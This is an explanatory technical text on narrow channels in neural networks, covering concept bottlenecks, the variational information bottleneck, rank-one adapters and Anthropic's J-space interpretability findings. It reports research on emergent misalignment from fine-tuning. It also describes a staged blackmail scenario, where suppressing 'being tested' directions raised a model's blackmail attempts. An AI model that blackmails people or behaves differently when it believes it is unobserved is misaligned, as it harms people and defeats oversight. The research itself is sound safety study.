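| blue circle | 0.91 | 1 |
| red square | 0.09 | 0 |
| blue square | 0.03 | 0 |

The concept is correct for every picture, but a second part with a few thresholds could also recover the colour from the score. The network could then get every colour right while appearing to use only roundness. Training the two parts together encourages this leakage, because the error in the final prediction also adjusts the concept scores. Training them separately removes that incentive, but scores can still differ between pictures for other reasons, such as the network's confidence. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that such scores encode more than the named concepts, and that the natural remedies don't fully prevent this.

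Rounding the scores limits $k$ yes-or-no concepts to $k$ bits, and it also tests whether the predictor uses anything besides the named concepts. If every score is already on the correct side of 0.5, rounding shouldn't affect a predictor that uses only those concepts. In this example, accuracy on colour would fall from 100% to 50%. Some loss can occur simply because the second part may never have been trained on scores of exactly 0 or 1, so it is better to retrain that part on rounded scores before comparing. Any remaining gap measures how much the predictor gained from the digits that rounding removes. The way to close the gap without those digits is to add the missing concept to the list.

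### A price per bit

Width is a crude limit, because one unit can carry many bits. The variational information bottleneck, which Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2016, charges for the bits themselves. For each input, every unit in the layer produces a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network passes on a random number drawn from that distribution. Unlike the method of Schulz and colleagues, which adds noise to a finished classifier, this one trains the network with the noise. The loss is

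$$\mathcal L = \text{average of } \bigl(-\log_2 q(y\mid t) + \beta\, C(x)\bigr),$$

where $q(y\mid t)$ is the probability given to the correct answer and $C(x)$ is the cost in bits. The cost measures how far the units' distributions are from a fixed reference. If the reference is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each unit costs

$$\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2}{2\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

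A unit that always has $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ carries no information and incurs no penalty. If a unit instead has $\mu=1$ for circles, $\mu=-1$ for squares and $\sigma=0.1$, the penalty is 3.3 bits. Shape contains only 1 bit of information, but the penalty can be larger because its average is an upper limit on $I(X;T)$. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.5 reduces the penalty to 1.2 bits, and the sign of the unit is then wrong about 2% of the time. Training therefore tends to make each activation as noisy as the task allows.

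$\beta$ sets the penalty for each bit the layer sends. Suppose that shape predicts the target 89% of the time, which reduces the uncertainty about the target by 0.5 bits. If the layer could send only the exact shape, which takes 1 bit, or nothing, sending it would lower the total loss at $\beta = 0.3$ but raise it at $\beta = 0.7$. A real layer can also send a noisy copy, which uses less than 1 bit. Retraining with a series of increasing values of $\beta$ would show which distinctions disappear first, and so which ones help the prediction least.

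That ranking is informative only if the layer can't just pass on a copy of the label. When the input determines the label, Kolchinsky and colleagues' result implies that such a copy is an ideal summary here too. Placing the layer early in the network makes a copy less likely, because the layers before it can't yet compute the label. The retina experiments suggest that the ranking would then depend on how many layers follow the narrow one.

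### Fine-tuning through a single direction

A narrow place can also restrict what a model learns in further training. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new data, and a low-rank adapter limits how much this can change a weight matrix $W$. The narrowest kind has rank one:

$$W' = W + b\,a^\top,\qquad W'h = Wh + (a\cdot h)\,b.$$

The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the vectors $a$ and $b$. At each token, the trained adapter adds one number, $a\cdot h$, times the direction $b$, which is the same for every token.

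Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B by fine-tuning it on bad advice, on topics such as medicine, through a single rank-one adapter. An adapter on an MLP's output matrix in that model has about 19,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 71 million in the matrix itself.

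The single rank-one adapter produced misaligned answers, but less often than larger adapters throughout a model, which produced them up to 40% of the time. Fine-tuning all the weights also caused emergent misalignment, so the effect doesn't depend on the restriction. The rank-one result shows that a very small change is enough to cause it. The adapter isn't a cut, because the rest of the stream bypasses it, and the knowledge needed to write a harmful answer was already in the model.

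Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested whether less restricted fine-tuning works through the same direction. They fine-tuned a model through nine rank-one adapters and took the average difference between its activations in misaligned and aligned answers. Removing that direction from models trained with larger adapters, including some trained on other datasets, also removed much of their misaligned behaviour, so the different runs had converged on something similar. They didn't run this test on models with all their weights retrained, so it doesn't show a full match with unrestricted fine-tuning. Of the nine adapters, six contributed to misalignment in general, while two were specific to the subject of the training data.

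A single direction can also represent more than one concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks when he added it to the activations at four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each worked for one task but pushed the model towards an unrelated task when added together. A rank-one adapter's strength varies from token to token, so it might trigger several behaviours in the same way. Researchers could check by fixing $a\cdot h$ at a range of values and testing the model on a wide set of questions at each value.

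## A small shared channel inside language models

The J-space is a limited channel in Claude's residual stream. It formed during ordinary training, whereas the retraining experiments made networks narrow on purpose. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for activations that the model could put into words if asked. They found that the same activations carry unspoken steps of its reasoning. Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

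### The Jacobian lens, step by step

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at a middle layer would, on average, change the model's output from then on.

1. Run the model on a passage and record the stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$.
2. Compute how much each number in the final layer's stream, at position $t$ and at later positions, would change if each number in $h_{\ell,t}$ changed slightly. These slopes form a table, the Jacobian.
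3. Average the tables over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, taken from text like the model's training data:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\quad\text{over passages and positions } t'\ge t.$$

4. Apply $J_\ell$ to an activation, then normalise the result and multiply it by the output matrix $W_U$, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary:

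$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

The reading consists of the highest-scoring tokens. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the slopes up to the second-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. Apart from the normalisation, the score of a token $w$ is the dot product of the activation with a fixed direction, $v_w=J_\ell^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the token's row in $W_U$. The vectors $v_w$ are the model's word directions, although some tokens are only pieces of words.

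Because the lens averages effects across passages, it picks out a general disposition to say a word. It misses directions whose effects depend on the context and cancel out, however strong they are in any one passage. Suppose one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in every passage, while another raises it by 2 in half the passages and lowers it by 2 in the rest. The averages are 0.5 and 0, so only the first direction contributes to the word direction for "spider".

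The logit lens in effect skips the first three steps and treats every layer as if it used the final layer's coordinates. *J-Space* (2026) compares it with the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens gave "spiders" as its top reading in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared with the logit lens only after layer 26.

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so on questions with an unspoken intermediate step it tends to show the final answer too early. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. But on questions like the one about the spider, removing a J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses.

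### Defining the J-space

Because the word directions may together span the whole stream, a weighted sum of all of them could describe any activation and would single nothing out. The definition therefore allows only a few directions at a time. The J-space at a layer is the set of all vectors of the form

$$a_1v_{w_1}+a_2v_{w_2}+\dots+a_kv_{w_k},\qquad a_i\ge 0,$$

for any choice of $k$ tokens, where $k$ is usually at most 25.

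For example, the four word directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ together span the plane, but with $k=1$ the J-space is only the four half-lines along the axes. The J-space component of the activation $(3,1)$ is the nearest point on those half-lines, $(3,0)$, which has 90% of the activation's squared length. The remainder is $(0,1)$. A real model has far too many combinations of word directions to check, so the researchers use an algorithm that finds a good approximation.

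### Where the channel is and how much it holds

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them on a scale from 0 to 100. Before about layer 38, the readings are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they contain abstract concepts that often persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, they instead show the token the model is about to produce.

To estimate capacity, the researchers rebuilt each activation from word directions, adding more until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the middle band, the median activation used about 25 directions. Together, these never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions did.

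As *J-Space* points out, this doesn't mean that the J-space takes up 10% of the stream's dimensions or holds 10% of its information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the choice of 25 active directions alone could convey up to about 330 bits. That is about twenty times the limit for one sampled token, so the channel is narrow only compared with the rest of the stream.

The 25 directions can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and counted how many appeared among the top 25 readings at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had already read appeared anywhere in the band, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The readings represented the category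 through its members. When the list changed from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

### Swapping one concept for another

A reading shows only that a concept is present, so the researchers also changed the concepts. To swap a source word $s$ for a target word $t$, they put the two word directions side by side in a matrix $V=[v_s\ v_t]$ and computed the activation's two coordinates, $c=V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchanged the coordinates:

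$$h' = h+V\bigl(\sigma(c)-c\bigr).$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two entries. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the part at right angles to both directions stays the same. After this swap, Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Across 50 such two-hop questions, the swap produced the answer for the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

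Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the intermediate swap worked only because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The earlier effect is good evidence that the model computes the intermediate concept first and then uses it.

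Another experiment compared the J-space with everything outside it. For each unspoken concept, the researchers averaged the activations from prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. Only about 10 to 15% of the resulting vector's variance lay in the J-space. The researchers then swapped different parts of these vectors on 90 questions.

| Part swapped | Answers that changed to match |
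|---|---|
| word directions alone | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| the rest of the vector | 28% |
| the rest, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their normal values | 6% |

The part with most of the variance had less than half the effect, and most of that effect depended on changes this part caused downstream in the J-space. A dimension count dominated by the highest-variance directions would have missed the part that mattered most for these questions.

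The J-space carries some concepts better than others. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in prompts that asked for different facts about them. At normal strength, 76 of 192 swaps worked, including 42 of 48 for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Doubling the strength raised the total to 101. Most failures came where the direction for the original word was only weakly active. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens.

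### One fact, two routes

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence had been inserted. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readings at similar rates in all these tasks, but only some of the answers depended on it.

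In another test, the relevant fact entered the J-space only when a question required it. To continue text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track the length of each line. When Sonnet 4.5 simply continued such a text, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readings. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the same swap changed the answer from F to S. The swap did not change where the model broke the lines.

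Whether the number directions are a functional bottleneck depends on the task, just as Llama needed certain layers for arithmetic but not for summaries.

### Removing the strongest directions

Swaps test one concept at a time. To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the activation's components along the ten most active word directions at each position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from giving its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers. As a control, they removed random directions over the medium range.

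The heavy version produced the collapse in multi-step reasoning, measured on two-hop questions that the intact model answered almost perfectly. On ordinary text, the likeliest next token stayed the same at most positions. Where it did change, the original prediction often depended on something the model had inferred from context, such as the topic of a medical paper. The researchers then tried fourteen tasks:

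- **Little affected, even by heavy ablation:** multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, finding answers in a passage, judging sentiment and judging grammar.
- **Reduced to well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5:** two-hop questions, analogies, open trivia questions, translation, summarisation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

School-level maths problems held up much better when the model could write its intermediate results into the text than when it answered directly.

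Gurnee and colleagues attribute the split to the difference between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. But the tasks that survived also have short answers that are in the prompt or come from a fixed set, while those that failed require the model to produce new words. Open trivia questions failed even though they often need only one fact, while multiple-choice questions survived. Sparing the ten most likely next tokens does not protect words the model will need a few tokens later.

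Deleting layers from Llama-3.1-8B produced a similar gap between scoring fixed answers and writing new text, so part of the pattern may be common to many kinds of damage. Removing random directions of the same size on each of the fourteen tasks would help separate the two explanations. The swaps are better evidence for Gurnee and colleagues' view, because the Spanish passage continued normally even though this required producing new words.

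In one experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest directions in the first third of the band while the model described its own experience. The model wrote much less about sensations and feelings, whereas control perturbations of the same size left its language near normal. Removing the directions had the same effect when the model described an imagined person's experience, so the effect isn't specific to how the model describes itself.

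In the staged blackmail scenario, the researchers removed only the word directions associated with being tested. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the removal also makes the model less likely to write that it is being tested, and that this alone could change what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because about 50 of the original runs never mentioned a test and none of them contained blackmail. At the 7% rate seen after the removal, about four of them would have contained an attempt.

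### Ambiguous inputs and the start of the band

If the lens shows nothing useful in the early layers, either there is nothing there for the model to put into words or the lens can't read it. One experiment looked for the start of the band without using the lens. The researchers took 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and 16 pairs of countries. In place of the country's input vector, they inserted a mixture,

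$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B+\alpha\,e_A,$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the input vectors for the two countries. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, they measured how far the activation at each layer had moved from its value for country B towards its value for country A:

$$s=\frac{(h_\alpha-h_0)\cdot(h_1-h_0)}{\lVert h_1-h_0\rVert^2}.$$

In the early layers, $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold. At the most ambiguous mixture, each sentence tended to fall on one side or the other. The J-space part of the activation split into two groups earlier than the rest. Halfway through the model, many values for the rest were still near the middle, but they split soon afterwards.

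This result supports the claim that something changes near the start of the band, but the change is gradual, because the range of $\alpha$ over which the activation switched narrowed steadily between about layers 21 and 42. The result doesn't show that the J-space determines the choice of country, because the rest of the stream also settles on one. The exact activations may still distinguish different mixtures, as they do in other networks where activations cluster.

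The lens can detect some words before layer 38. In the same experiment, an unmixed country's name appeared in the readings after only a few layers. But the word directions at those depths lie close to a small subspace, which makes it harder for the lens to tell words apart. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens could be missing content that is present in the early layers.

### How far it counts as a bottleneck

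Information can bypass the J-space, so it is not a cut, and tasks such as continuing a Spanish passage depend on the rest of the stream. For two-hop questions, it behaves like a functional bottleneck, since removing its strongest directions destroys performance and little of the unspoken concept's effect bypasses it. This conclusion applies only to the concepts that the researchers swapped.

The measured size of the channel also depends on the list of words. In the blackmail scenario, the lens shows "black" because "blackmail" isn't a single token in Claude's vocabulary. The lens splits ideas such as "photosynthesis" in the same way. The swaps also worked less well for concepts with longer names. A set of readings such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related.

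To include words longer than one token, the researchers built a separate direction for each of about 12,700 common words. They averaged the activations at points where the word would naturally come next, and corrected for directions in which all activations vary. Swapping the Tchaikovsky direction for the Beethoven one changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which swapping the first-token directions "tch" and "beeth" couldn't do.

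Another experimental version, which reads whole phrases, accounted for 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5. This figure is hard to compare with the original 10% because it was calculated after a rescaling. A fuller list of concepts could therefore make the channel look larger.

Like other measures based on variance, the 10% figure also depends on the choice of coordinates. Murphy and Brostow (2026) note in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that a change of coordinates at one layer can alter lengths and angles, and therefore shares of variance, without changing the network's function. The swaps and ablations are therefore more important evidence about reliance on the channel than the percentage is.

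### The workspace interpretation and its tests

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace. In global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when a shared, limited channel broadcasts it to those processes. The comparison concerns access to information, and the researchers take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

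Anthropic invited outside comments before publication. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, propose testing language models in ways that researchers already test people. Gurnee and colleagues ran experiments in response to several of the proposals.

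| Test in people | Version for a language model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| whether a faint stimulus enters awareness all at once | vary the strength of an input gradually | with mixed countries, a switch near the start of the band |
| whether two tasks interfere | hold a concept in mind during silent arithmetic | the answer reached the top five readings in 72% of trials, compared with 95% for arithmetic alone |
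| whether a person can avoid an obvious response | name a country that the sentence does not imply | without the implied country's direction early in the band, failures were about five times as common |
| whether a person can link events across a gap | predict the last word of a sequence from its first | in preliminary results, ablation impaired longer gaps but not adjacent words |
| whether a person notices an overall pattern that breaks a local one | predict sequences such as AAAAB | the commentary gives no result |
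| whether a person monitors errors and confidence | look for signs of both in the readings | "damn" and words for failure when the model was told not to think of something |

The ablation in the third result barely affected the model's ability to name the implied country. So the early direction seems to help the model suppress an answer, while directions later in the band help it say one.

The last result is weaker. The failure words appeared in 93% of trials with the instruction not to think of something, and in none with the instruction to think of it. This links the words to the instruction, but Gurnee and colleagues haven't shown that the failure itself causes them.

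Dehaene and Naccache think it is unclear whether the model's capacity limits resemble those of people. The model held two concepts at once with almost no loss in performance, and its arithmetic got only moderately worse. They also stress that the brain's workspace keeps its contents active through loops, while a transformer processes each token in a single forward pass.

In the same set of commentaries, researchers from Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that Claude has representations with special access to report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single channel. Words for arithmetic and words for creative writing might each have their own mechanisms, and the lens would still find both because both affect what the model says.

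Their doubt applies to the evidence for broadcasting. Gurnee and colleagues found that MLPs amplify word directions up to ten times as strongly as random ones, and that a few attention heads specialise in copying these word directions between positions. When they removed the top 1% of these heads, 67% of the top 25 readings survived at the most affected layers, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. But the lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so we should expect some extra amplification. A better comparison would use directions that influence the output equally but that the model cannot put into words.

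### Repeating the work on other models

Nanda's commentary includes a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens computed from 25 passages. Reading and swapping concepts worked in tests with several languages and with misspelled words. Swaps had a weak positive effect on which item the model said it was thinking of. The layers formed two or three overlapping middle bands instead of one clear block. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this may be because he made mistakes in his set-up or because the model is weaker.

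On two-hop questions in Qwen, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that are closely related in the model's activations. The same comparison in Claude had distinguished a real intermediate step from a disguised answer, so the replication does not confirm that part of the claim for Qwen. Nanda still finds the overall evidence for a working memory convincing, especially the Claude experiments in which swapping a rhyme changed the words leading up to it.

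Later work used the lens on more models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) redirected many of that model's answers by swapping two word directions. Swapping random pairs of tokens did not have this effect.

Murphy and Brostow computed word directions for 45 language, vision and multimodal models. For 23 language models from five families, they used the CKA score to measure how similarly the models arranged the same 1,456 words. The average score between families rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 near the end. The output matrices alone scored 0.64, so a large part of the agreement doesn't come from the layers in between. In the earliest layers, applying the Jacobian lowered the agreement, as one would expect if the lens is unreliable there.

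Murphy and Brostow also found that a rotation fitted on 6,000 words could map other words' directions from one language model to another. The rotated directions kept 92% of the steering effect achieved by the best linear map. These results make it unlikely that word directions are unique to Claude. The experiments don't test the limited capacity, though, because Murphy and Brostow use "J-space" to mean all the word directions, without the restriction to a few at a time.

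Nanda's group also found a kind of concept in Qwen that a lens with an English vocabulary could easily miss. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence". These tokens appeared in the readings for puns, crossword clues and lines of verse, where the type of text was unclear. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the tokens' directions, the model recognised puns and wordplay less often. Removing the directions had little effect, so the tokens' role is still uncertain. If similar concepts exist in Claude but have no single token, the J-lens would leave them outside the J-space even if the model relied on them.
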